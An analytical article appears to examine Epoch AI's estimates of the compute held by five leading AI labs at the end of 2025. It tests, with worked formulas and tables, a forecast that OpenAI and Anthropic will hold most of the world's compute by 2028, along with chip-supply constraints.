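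Epoch AI then estimates which chips use that power. OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia chips in 2025 and tends to rent them for years, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, shifted by the deployment lag. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s, which need 1,500 W each, and a million older A100s, which need 1,000 W each. The H100s would account for 60 percent of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s.

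The last step converts power into H100e. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every newer one. If each newer chip is treated as a GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100e, then 1.48 older chips and one newer chip together provide 4.01 H100e and need about 4,240 W, or roughly 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 MW would give 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes some less efficient A100s, and its central estimate is 1.74 million.

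Several of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The central estimate is the median result, and 90 percent of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100e. The low end largely reflects the small chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling, in which case OpenAI would have just over 1 million.

OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a separate check. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divided it by the price of renting chips, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The spending and power methods rely on different disclosures, so their close agreement is good evidence for the estimate. They agree less well for the end of 2024, where the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

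### The other four labs

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The last column shows each as a share of the compute running worldwide, which Epoch AI estimates at 16 million H100e.

| Lab | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
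| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4.0% |

The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about 52 percent of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which over roughly 1,380 MW comes to 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 percent would lower the estimate by only 15 percent.

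Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. It reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, and 42 percent of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100e. But spending may understate what Anthropic held at the end of the year, because Trainium2 is cheap for the compute it provides and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. The data centers also support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium at two Amazon sites alone, and Anthropic was also renting many Nvidia chips and TPUs. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which is about 660,000 H100e.

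Google DeepMind is Google's main AI lab, and its share of the company's compute is hard to determine. Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million of the 5 million H100e Google owns were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes selling its Gemini models to companies. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, which comes to 46 percent of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

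The 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesses. One line in the 2025 accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, consists mostly of shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development. DeepMind also gets more compute for its money because it mainly uses Google's own chips. But Google's advertising, search and translation need a lot of compute too. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or barely half as much.

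The compute used by Meta's lab is just as hard to separate from the rest of the company's. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running, but it also uses AI chips to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of the running compute, though the share could be anywhere from 33 to 80 percent, a range Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". It also adds to the lab's total roughly 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented.

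The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest of the five, because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips are in its two large data centers near Memphis. Those had at least 554,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for rented and smaller sites, and assumes a one-in-three chance that part of the next expansion was already running. Epoch AI's announcement of the dataset gives a slightly lower central estimate, 615,000.

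### Two labs or five

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.93 million H100e, and the five labs had 6.15 million. Their shares of the world's compute depend on the assumed deployment lag, because Epoch AI gives a different world total for each lag.

| World total | What it includes | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million H100e | Running chips, if deployment takes two quarters | 24% | 51% |
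| 16 million H100e | Running chips, if deployment takes one quarter | 18% | 38% |
| 20 million H100e | All chips sold | 15% | 31% |

The 51 percent figure is too high, because a longer lag would also lower the estimates for the labs. With a two-quarter lag, only about 55 percent of Google's chips and 62 percent of Meta's would have been running, and fewer of OpenAI's chips would have been new. Recalculating with those figures gives the five labs about 45 percent of the 12 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about 22 percent. This agrees with Epoch AI's view that the five probably had less than half.

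Uncertainty about how much compute the labs have matters about as much. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 13 percent of the 16 million if both were at the bottom of their intervals, and 24 percent if both were at the top. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. How cloud sales are counted matters less. Adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total would raise the pair's share from 18 to about 21 percent, while leaving out 16 percent of Anthropic's compute would lower it to about 17 percent.

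The number of labs counted matters much more than any of this. With a total of 16 million H100e, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would have to grow 2.7 times to reach half, while the five labs' share would have to grow only 1.3 times. If each group's compute grew a third faster than the world's total, the rate in Epoch AI's naive illustration, the five labs would reach half by about the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would reach it in mid-2029.

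Google and Meta could also bring the five labs closer to half by reassigning chips they already own. If they gave their labs all the running chips they use for advertising, search and other products, the five would have about 7.7 million H100e, or 48 percent of the total. Neither company is likely to do that while advertising pays for so much of its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve, so they have to rent more chips from other companies, which may include another lab. When SpaceX rented its first Memphis data center to Anthropic, about 280,000 H100e moved from one of the five labs to another, which raised the two-lab share but left the five-lab share unchanged.

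A forecast that "a few labs" will control most compute is therefore much more likely to be right if it counts Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among them. Patel's version leaves them out. For OpenAI and Anthropic to go from 18 percent of the world's compute to half by the end of 2028, their combined share has to grow by about 40 percent a year for three years. It grew at about that rate or faster in 2025. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the two labs' compute grew almost fivefold that year, from 0.59 million H100e, while the world's total tripled. If the higher, spending-based estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 is right, their compute grew closer to fourfold and their share grew by 37 percent.

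## How a share of new compute becomes a share of all compute

In the bicycle example, one family owned 10 of a village's first 100 bicycles and 25 of the next 50, or 23 percent in all. If each new bicycle is four times as fast as an old one, and we add up speed instead of counting bicycles, the family has 10 + 25 × 4 = 110 units out of 100 + 50 × 4 = 300, or 37 percent. If the new bicycles were a thousand times as fast, it would have 49.9 percent. Its share can never reach half, because the neighbors bought the other 25 new bicycles and theirs are just as fast.

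Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of all new compute by the end of 2027. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that better chips would then give them "another multiplier". That multiplier also applies to Google's and Meta's new chips, so it can raise the two labs' share of all compute toward their share of recent additions, but not above it. If the two labs took exactly half of each year's new compute from now on, they would never hold a majority, however good the chips became.

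### The formula

Sort the compute running at the end of 2028 into four groups by age: the starting base, which was already running at the start of 2026, and the additions of 2026, 2027 and 2028. Each group has three numbers. Let g be its size in gigawatts, e the compute it delivers per watt (with the starting base set at 1), and s the fraction of it that the labs use. The group then provides g × e units of compute, of which the labs have s × g × e. Adding up the groups gives

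share of the installed base = Σ (s × g × e) / Σ (g × e)

where Σ means the sum over all four groups. For the bicycles, this is (0.1 × 100 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 × 4) / (100 × 1 + 50 × 4), the same 110 out of 300.

The formula is an average of the four values of s, weighted by each group's share of the world's compute. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the labs' share of all compute can't exceed their share of additions in their best year. It stays below that level as long as chips from years when their share was lower are still running.

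Better chips affect the result only because the labs' share has been rising. A higher e in 2028 gives more weight to 2028, when s is highest, and less to the starting base, where s was lowest. If the labs had always taken the same share, e would cancel out.

The sum is easier to follow as a shortfall, the amount of compute by which the labs miss half of the world's total. A year in which they take less than half of the additions increases the shortfall. A year at exactly half leaves it unchanged, and only a year above half reduces it. To reach a majority in the last year, the labs therefore need half of that year's additions plus enough to cover the whole shortfall:

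share of additions needed = 50% + shortfall / (g × e in the last year)

### Patel's figures in the formula

The table assumes a starting base of 20 GW, of which the labs have 3.3 GW. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for itself and attributed 1.4 GW to Anthropic. The labs therefore start with 16.5 percent, within the 15 to 20 percent that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. The other figures in the table are Patel's, and the 45 percent for 2027 is the middle of his range.

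| Group | Size (GW) | Labs' share of the group | Labs' part (GW) | Labs' share of all GW by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the start of 2026 | 20 | 16.5% | 3.3 | 16.5% |
| Additions in 2026 | 30 | 30% | 9.0 | 24.6% |
| Additions in 2027 | 50 | 45% | 22.5 | 34.8% |
| Additions in 2028 | 70 | ? | ? | ? |

By the end of 2027 the world has 100 GW of compute and the labs have 34.8 GW, which is 15.2 GW short of half. The world adds another 70 GW in 2028. To hold half of the total by the end of that year, the labs need half of the new capacity plus the 15.2 GW shortfall, or 50.2 GW, which is 72 percent of what the world adds.

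This count treats all watts as equal. Patel's forecast is about flops, so the next step is to put in values for e. The table below uses four assumptions:

- Chips don't improve at all, which is the same as counting watts.
- All chips from 2026 onwards do four times as much per watt as the starting base, and then progress stops. Four is the middle of Patel's range of 3 to 5.
- Each year's chips do 1.4 times as much per watt as the last year's, the faster of Epoch AI's two long-run estimates for peak speed.
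- Each year's chips do twice as much per watt as the last year's.

Doubling every year greatly overstates how quickly peak speed improves, but not how quickly chips get better at running AI agents. The average H100e became almost 1.8 times as good at running them in a year, even before counting any gain in 8-bit speed per watt.

With gains of 1.4 times a year, for example, the four groups provide 20, 42, 98 and 192 units of compute. At the end of 2027 the labs have 60 of the 160 units, which is 20 short of half. To reach half by the end of 2028, they need half of the 192 units added that year plus the missing 20, which are about 10 percent of the additions, so they need about 60 percent in total. The last three columns show the labs' share of all compute at the end of 2028 for three possible shares of that year's additions.

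| Improvement in compute per watt | Weight of the 2028 chips | 2028 share needed for a majority | Result if they take 50% | Result if they take 60% | Result if they take 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 72% | 41% | 45% | 51% |
| One fourfold step in 2026 | 45% | 65% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| 1.4 times a year | 55% | 60% | 44% | just under 50% | 58% |
| Doubling every year | 67% | 55% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

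If the labs take half of the compute added in 2028, which is about the share Patel expects them to be taking when the year begins, they end the year with 41 to 47 percent of all compute. If they take three quarters, they end with a majority in every case, though only barely when compute is measured in watts.

Patel's fourfold jump helps the labs less than an improvement of 1.4 times a year. The jump shrinks the starting base almost to nothing, but it raises the value of chips from 2026, 2027 and 2028 equally, and the labs took only 30 percent in 2026. The labs need 65 percent of the 2028 additions with a threefold jump, 64 percent with a fivefold jump, and 62 percent even with an infinite one, which would make every chip from before 2026 count for nothing. The dispute over whether new chips are 3 or 5 times better than old ones therefore barely affects the forecast. Progress between 2026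 and 2028 matters much more because it gives the labs' strongest year more weight relative to their weaker ones.

Patel's forecast is conditional on the trend continuing, and the result depends on whether the labs' share keeps rising by the same number of points or by the same proportion. It rose from 30 to 45 percent in a year, or 15 points. On a straight line through the middle of each year, it would pass half shortly before the end of 2027, as Patel says, and average 60 percent in 2028. In the table's 60 percent column, the labs end up with 45 to 53 percent of the world's compute, and they miss a majority by a fraction of a point if chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. If their share instead grew by half again, as it did from 30 to 45 percent, it would reach 67.5 percent in 2028. The labs would then have 48 percent of the world's watts and, in the three cases where chips improve, 51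 to 58 percent of its compute.

On Patel's premises, the labs would have close to half of all compute at the end of 2028, and small changes in the inputs could put them above or below half. If they took only 40 percent of the additions in 2027, the share of 2028 additions they need to reach half would rise from 72 to 75 percent in watts, and from 60 to 63 percent with gains of 1.4 times a year. If they took 50 percent in 2027, those shares would fall to 68 and 58 percent.

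Patel's 30 percent figure for 2026 is also uncertain. He said that both labs would end the year above 5 GW. If they ended it with exactly 10 GW between them, they would have added 6.7 GW, or 22 percent of 30 GW. To reach 30 percent, they would have to end the year with a little over 6 GW each. If their share in 2026 were 22 percent, they would need 75 percent of the watts added in 2028.

Patel's forecast is more likely to be wrong about when the labs pass half of the world's compute than about whether their share is rising. If the labs take half of the additions in 2028 and miss a majority, they will still be 15.2 GW short of half. Patel expects the world to add 90 to 100 GW in 2029, so the same shortfall would be a smaller part of that year's additions. At 95 GW, the labs would need 66 percent of the additions to reach half, or 55 or 56 percent if chips keep improving 1.4 times a year. A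 forecast of "most of the world's compute by 2029 or 2030" would therefore require the labs to take a noticeably smaller share of new compute than Patel's does.

### Better chips, scrapped chips and chips that change hands

The bound assumes that the labs and everyone else buy equally good chips in the same year. If the labs got better ones, their share of the year's new compute would exceed their share of the new watts. If the labs' new chips deliver r times as much compute per watt as everyone else's, a lab share of s in watts becomes s × r / (s × r + 1 − s) in compute. For example, if the labs had half of the new watts and their chips were 1.2 times as efficient, they would get 54.5 percent of the new compute. The weighted average still holds if shares of compute replace shares of watts.

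To make up the forecast's whole shortfall, r would have to be large. In the case with gains of 1.4 times a year, labs that took half of the 2028 watts would need chips 1.5 times as efficient as their rivals' to reach the required 60 percent. Nothing in the fleets of late 2025 points to such an advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU fleet provided about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, the Nvidia fleet 945 and Amazon's Trainium2 754. The TPUs were thus only 1.3 times as efficient as Trainium2, which made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, while Google had most of the TPUs.

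China is the most likely source of a gap. Patel estimates that less than 10 percent of new AI capacity is there, and he expects China to add 5 to 10 GW of domestically made chips in 2028, all of them worse than the American ones. For 2029, he said 50 GW made up mostly of such chips might be worth only 20 GW of American ones. If 7 of the 70 GW added in 2028 were discounted at the same rate, they would count as 2.8 GW, and the year's additions would shrink to 65.8 GW. The labs' 35 GW would then be 53 percent of the total instead of 50, which is less than a third of the increase needed to reach 60 percent.

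Retiring old chips instead lowers g for the oldest group only, so the labs' overall share is still an average of the remaining shares and can't exceed the highest one. If everyone scrapped the whole starting base by the end of 2028, the labs would need 62 percent of that year's watts for a majority, the same as with an infinitely large jump in efficiency. With efficiency gains of 1.4 times a year, they would need 57 percent. In these two cases, labs that took half of the 2028 additions would end up with only 44 to 46 percent of all compute.

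Owners also have little reason to scrap anything yet. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and every type of chip available without a long contract had sold out. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its world total.

The labs can also raise their share of existing compute by taking over chips that others have been using, as Anthropic did when it rented SpaceX's first Memphis data center. Epoch AI notes that the top labs may buy out more compute in this way, though long contracts tie up much of what exists. Each gigawatt they take over reduces their shortfall from half of the world's compute by a full gigawatt, while a gigawatt of new capacity reduces it by only half as much because it also raises the world's total.

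Takeovers so far have been small. The Memphis site's 280,000 H100e would draw about 0.4 GW if all its chips were H100s. Labs that took half of the watts added in 2028 would still be 15.2 GW short, and would need to take over about 37 data centers of that size to close the gap. Takeovers are still the only real way around the bound because, unlike better chips, they can in principle raise the labs' share of all compute above their best share of additions.

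### How large the world's fleet was at the start

The worked example starts with 20 GW, but the world total mentioned in the podcast, over 200 GW at the end of 2028, implies a much larger starting base. The three years of additions come to only 150 GW, so the base would have to be about 50 GW. If 2028 brought 80 GW, which Dylan Patel calls the upper bound, the base would be 40 GW. Patel also said that this year's chips "didn't double the number of watts deployed". If he meant all the watts in operation, the base must have been above 30 GW, but he may have been comparing this year's additions with last year's.

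Epoch AI's data support the lower figure. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, at 945 per megawatt, would need about 21 GW, or 17 GW counting only the 16 million that were probably running. Epoch AI also estimates that all these chips and their buildings would need 30 GW, which it calculated by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5. The chips alone would therefore need 12 GW, and servers and other computing equipment raise that by a factor of about 1.74, which again gives 21 GW. This agreement supports the conversion from chips to power but not the chip count, because both calculations use the same sales estimates. A base of 50 GW would have required about 47 million H100e at the same efficiency, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of total sales.

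The table shows what share of the 2028 additions the labs would need with different starting bases, keeping their own starting capacity at 3.3 GW.

| Starting base | No improvement | One fourfold step | 1.4 times a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 72% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 30 GW | 79% | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| 50 GW | 93% | 70% | 68% | 58% |

If the 30 GW includes cooling, the middle row slightly understates the labs' capacity relative to that total, because their 3.3 GW excludes cooling. Adding cooling to their figure in the same proportion would lower the 79 percent to 77 percent.

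With a base of 50 GW, the distinction between watts and flops matters much more. The labs would need 93 percent of a year's additions in watts, which is unattainable. A single fourfold gain in performance per watt lowers that to 70 percent when compute is counted in flops, because better chips dilute a large old fleet that belongs mostly to others. If Patel had a base of this size in mind, it makes sense that he relied so heavily on performance per watt. With the 20 GW that the sales data suggest, the old fleet is much smaller, so the labs start closer to a majority and efficiency helps them less.

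### The tripling path

On the faster route that Dwarkesh Patel raised, each lab triples its capacity every year, from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to 6, 18 and then 54 GW. For the two labs together, the path looks like this:

| Year | Labs' capacity at year's end (GW) | Labs' additions (GW) | World's additions (GW) | Labs' share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| 2027 | 36 | 24 | 50 | 48% |
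| 2028 | 108 | 72 | 70 | 103% |

If the labs' additions triple each year, their shares in the first two years are almost the same as in Patel's forecast. In the third year, the labs would have to add 72 GW, more than the roughly 70 GW he expects the whole world to add. Tripling looks like a continuation of the trend for two years and then becomes impossible, because the world's additions rise by only 20 GW a year.

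Whether this growth is strictly impossible depends on how the starting figure is rounded. If the labs started from 3.3 GW instead of 4, tripling each year would take them to 9.9, 29.7 and 89.1 GW. In 2028 they would add 59.4 GW, or 85 percent of the 70 GW added worldwide, and end the year with 52 percent of the world total. That is arithmetically possible, but it would leave 10.6 GW of that year's new capacity for Google, Meta, China, every other AI company and all other cloud customers.

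Dylan Patel replied that a combined 100 GW would take 70 to 80 percent of the 2028 additions, but that estimate is too low on his own figures. The labs would have to add 64 GW to the 36 GW on the tripling path, which is 91 percent of 70 GW. The share falls to 80 percent only if additions reach his upper bound of 80 GW. If the labs start from the 34.8 GW in the worked example, the shares are 93 and 82 percent. From that start, 70 to 80 percent of 70 GW would bring them to 84 to 91 GW.

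But those 84 to 91 GW would be 49 to 53 percent of the 170 GW in the worked example, and a larger share of the example's total compute. The labs could miss the 100 GW goal by a wide margin and still fulfill Patel's original forecast, but only if their share of the 2028 additions were close to or above the 55 to 72 percent in that example.

### Growing a third faster than the world

Epoch AI's illustration from May 2026 uses growth rates instead of gigawatts. Two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year and reaches about 80 percent within five years. Dean combined growth rates in the same way.

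Epoch AI's range for the labs' share is 15 to 20 percent. If the labs start in that range at the end of 2025 and their compute grows a third faster than the world's each year, their share grows by a factor of 2.37 in three years, to 36 to 47 percent at the end of 2028. They pass half in early 2029 if they started at 20 percent, and in early 2030 if they started at 15. To hold a majority by the end of 2028, their compute would have to grow 36 to 49 percent faster than the world's each year.

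The growth rates also imply the labs' share of new compute, so the illustration can be compared with Patel's forecast. If the world triples its compute in a year and the labs quadruple theirs, the world adds 2 units for every unit it had and the labs add 3. The labs' share of new compute is therefore 1.5 times their share of all compute at the start of the year.

| Year | Share of all compute at the start | Share of the year's additions | Share of all compute at the end |
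|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2027 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 2028 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 2029 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 2030 | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| 2031 | 84% | 126% | impossible |

In the table, the labs' share of additions is 30 percent in 2026, the same as Patel's figure, and 40 percent in 2027, the low end of his range. Epoch AI and Patel therefore describe nearly the same path until the end of 2027. They differ in 2028, when Epoch AI's growth rates give the labs 53 percent of additions, while Patel's conclusion requires 55 to 72 percent under the worked example's assumptions.

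The illustration breaks down in the sixth year, when the labs would need more chips than the industry makes. Their compute is part of the world's total, so the two can't keep growing at fixed rates forever if the labs' rate is higher. While the labs are small, their growth barely affects the total, and the two rates are nearly independent. Once they have two thirds of all compute, quadrupling their share of it while the total triples would take every new chip. After that, either the world's compute has to grow faster or the labs' has to grow more slowly, as Epoch AI also concludes. If the labs reached 100 percent, the two rates would be equal by definition.

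Comparing the labs' compute with everyone else's, instead of with a total that includes their own, avoids this problem. In the first year of the illustration, the labs' compute quadruples and everyone else's grows 2.75-fold, so the ratio between the two rises by 45 percent. If it rose by 45 percent every year, the labs' share of all compute would grow from 20 percent to 43 percent by the end of 2028, pass half in autumn 2029 and reach 62 percent after five years, compared with about 80 percent in the original illustration. With a starting share of 15 percent, the same method gives 33 percent at the end of 2028 and a majority only around the end of 2030. The two methods give similar results in the early years but diverge as the share rises, so extrapolating the share itself is most misleading at the levels that decide whether the forecast comes true.

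The assumption that the world's compute triples each year already looks a little high. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, show up in Nvidia's accounts. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total compute will eventually grow at that rate too.

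Slower growth in the world's compute raises the labs' share only if their own growth holds up. If they still quadrupled their compute every year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, the latest yearly figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, their share would rise from 15–20 percent at the end of 2025 to 55–73 percent at the end of 2028. But slower world growth also means less new compute is available, so to keep quadrupling, the labs would have to take 67–89 percent of the compute added in 2028.

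On Patel's own figures, the world's capacity in watts grows 2.5-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028. If the labs' growth multiple in 2028 were a third larger than the world's, or about 2.3-fold, their share of new capacity would have to be 1.8 times their share of existing capacity. Labs that started the year with 55 percent of all capacity would need every new chip to grow that fast. If the world's capacity tripled in a year instead, they would reach that limit at two thirds.

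## How much compute the world will add each year to 2028

The labs' projected shares all depend on Patel's forecast that the world will add 30 GW of compute in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's sales data, converted from H100e to gigawatts, provide a check on that forecast.

### Checking the gigawatts against chip sales

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the H100e that chipmakers sold in each quarter. The period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold, so 3.3 is too high for today. The newer figure from Epoch AI, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, is a better guide to 2026. It converts into gigawatts as follows:

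1. Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to 2.7, 3.0 and 3.9 million H100e. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 1.26 times a quarter, so the fourth quarter would bring 4.9 million and the whole year 14.5 million.
2. At the same rate, chipmakers would sell about 36 million H100e in 2026.
3. Chips take about a quarter to start running. The compute that comes into operation in 2026 therefore consists of chips sold from October 2025 to September 2026, or about 29 million H100e.
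4. A gigawatt of GB300s provides about 1.14 million H100e. The 29 million would need 25 GW, and the 36 million about 32 GW.

Patel's 30 GW is between the two results. Epoch AI found that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies a slightly lower figure. Chipmakers had sold about 16.5 million H100e by the end of September 2025, so the same growth rate would add 26 million, or 23 GW, over the next 12 months. Patel may also be counting cooling in his 30 GW, which would leave only about 21 GW for computing equipment. The two sources agree about as closely as can be expected from such rough figures.

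Patel expects growth in annual additions to slow to 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028, measured in watts. If each year's chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's, additions grow 2.3-fold and then 2.0-fold in H100e. The table starts every path at 30 GW and shows what would happen if Epoch AI's growth rates continued instead, with the same improvement in chips.

| Growth in additions | 2026 (GW) | 2027 (GW) | 2028 (GW) | Three-year total (GW) |
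|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 30 | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| 2.5-fold a year in H100e | 30 | 54 | 96 | 179 |
| 3.3-fold a year in H100e | 30 | 71 | 167 | 267 |

The difference is small in 2027 but large in 2028, when the recent trend would add 96 GW. Patel calls 80 GW the upper bound, so he expects additions to fall below the trend. In the compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario that builds on Dean's earlier projections, growth also slows, from 3.4-fold a year historically to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The forecast starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, so 2.2-fold growth would add 36 GW that year. It reaches about 370 GW by 2031.

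### Memory and chip factories

An AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, and a package that connects them. Packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The shortage eased because the industry could expand packaging quickly. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later.

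HBM has been harder to expand. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) still treated HBM as the bottleneck and used projected HBM shipments to estimate how many chips the industry could make through 2027.

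HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect that ratio to approach four this year. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of memory demand in 2026 but takes roughly a quarter of the wafers. Newer AI chips also use more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin has 50 percent more than the first Blackwell chips (the B200's generation), and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin.

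Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM in large quantities. Micron has suggested that it can supply only half to two-thirds of the demand it expects, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. The three companies could convert more of their ordinary memory lines to HBM, but some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, so ordinary memory now earns them about as much as HBM. AI companies will have to pay more for HBM to make converting those lines more profitable. Weaker sales of phones and laptops would help only a little, since Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent drop would free about 3 percent of the world's DRAM.

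By March 2026 they ranked processor wafers as an even tighter limit than memory. In 2025 AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. But Rubin, TPUv7 and Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, and AI products will take just under 60 percent of its output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. That will leave few N3 wafers to take from other buyers. Even in 2026, giving AI a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones would yield only about 0.7 million Rubin chips, or roughly 2 GW.

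That conversion uses a figure Dwarkesh Patel quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast, 55,000 N3 wafers for each gigawatt of Rubin systems. At that rate, 50 GW of Rubins would take 2.75 million wafers and 70 GW would take 3.85 million. Epoch AI estimates that factories worldwide produced only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on all 3- to 5-nanometer processes for 2025's chips, including phone and computer chips. Some of the chips added in 2027 and 2028 will use other processes, so the N3 shortage doesn't rule out Patel's figures, but reaching them would require a far larger output of advanced chips than the industry had in 2025.

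A new chip factory, or fab, can't help much by 2028 unless construction is already well under way. Building one takes two to four years and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Even on the shortest schedule, a fab started today wouldn't open before the end of 2028. Wafers would have to leave the fab by about June 2028 to count at the end of that year, because TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and installation takes roughly another quarter.

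The supply for 2028 therefore depends mostly on decisions chipmakers have already made, many of them cautious. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and TSMC's spending passed its previous peak only in 2025. Customers have booked TSMC's next-generation 2-nanometer process through 2028. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short for two years.

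### Lithography, and why suppliers don't expand faster

Every advanced fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It ships roughly 50 a year at about $350 million each, according to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology show. Patel expects about 100 a year by 2030. ASML can't increase production much faster because its machines depend on mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which needs time to expand.

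Doubling in four years is growth of only 19 percent a year, much slower than the growth in compute. But lithography machines last for years, so the number in use keeps rising. *Europe 2031* estimates that there will be around 700 by 2031, enough to make 390 to 430 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards if half of their capacity goes to AI. Patel's additions total 150 GW by the end of 2028. If the world then added 95 GW in 2029 and 100 GW in each of the next two years, the total would reach 445 GW in 2031, slightly more than the machines could make. Lithography would therefore become the limit around 2031, well after the date of Patel's forecast.

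Dwarkesh Patel doubted that supply would stay so tight when there is so much money to be made. He estimated that a $6 billion investment in a fab buys the capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year, and he assumed that each gigawatt earns AI companies $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's gigawatt earns for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. Dylan Patel's annual figures per gigawatt for Anthropic were lower, from $50 billion to a little over $60 billion, but even at $50 billion, five-year revenue would be more than 100 times the investment in the fab.

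Dylan Patel agreed that money on this scale would eventually expand supply, but said that the data center, the power and the lab's research also have to be paid for, and that demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, for example, only recently accepted that it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. Patel thought $10 billion would persuade the company to build more, but didn't expect anyone to offer it this year or in the next two years.

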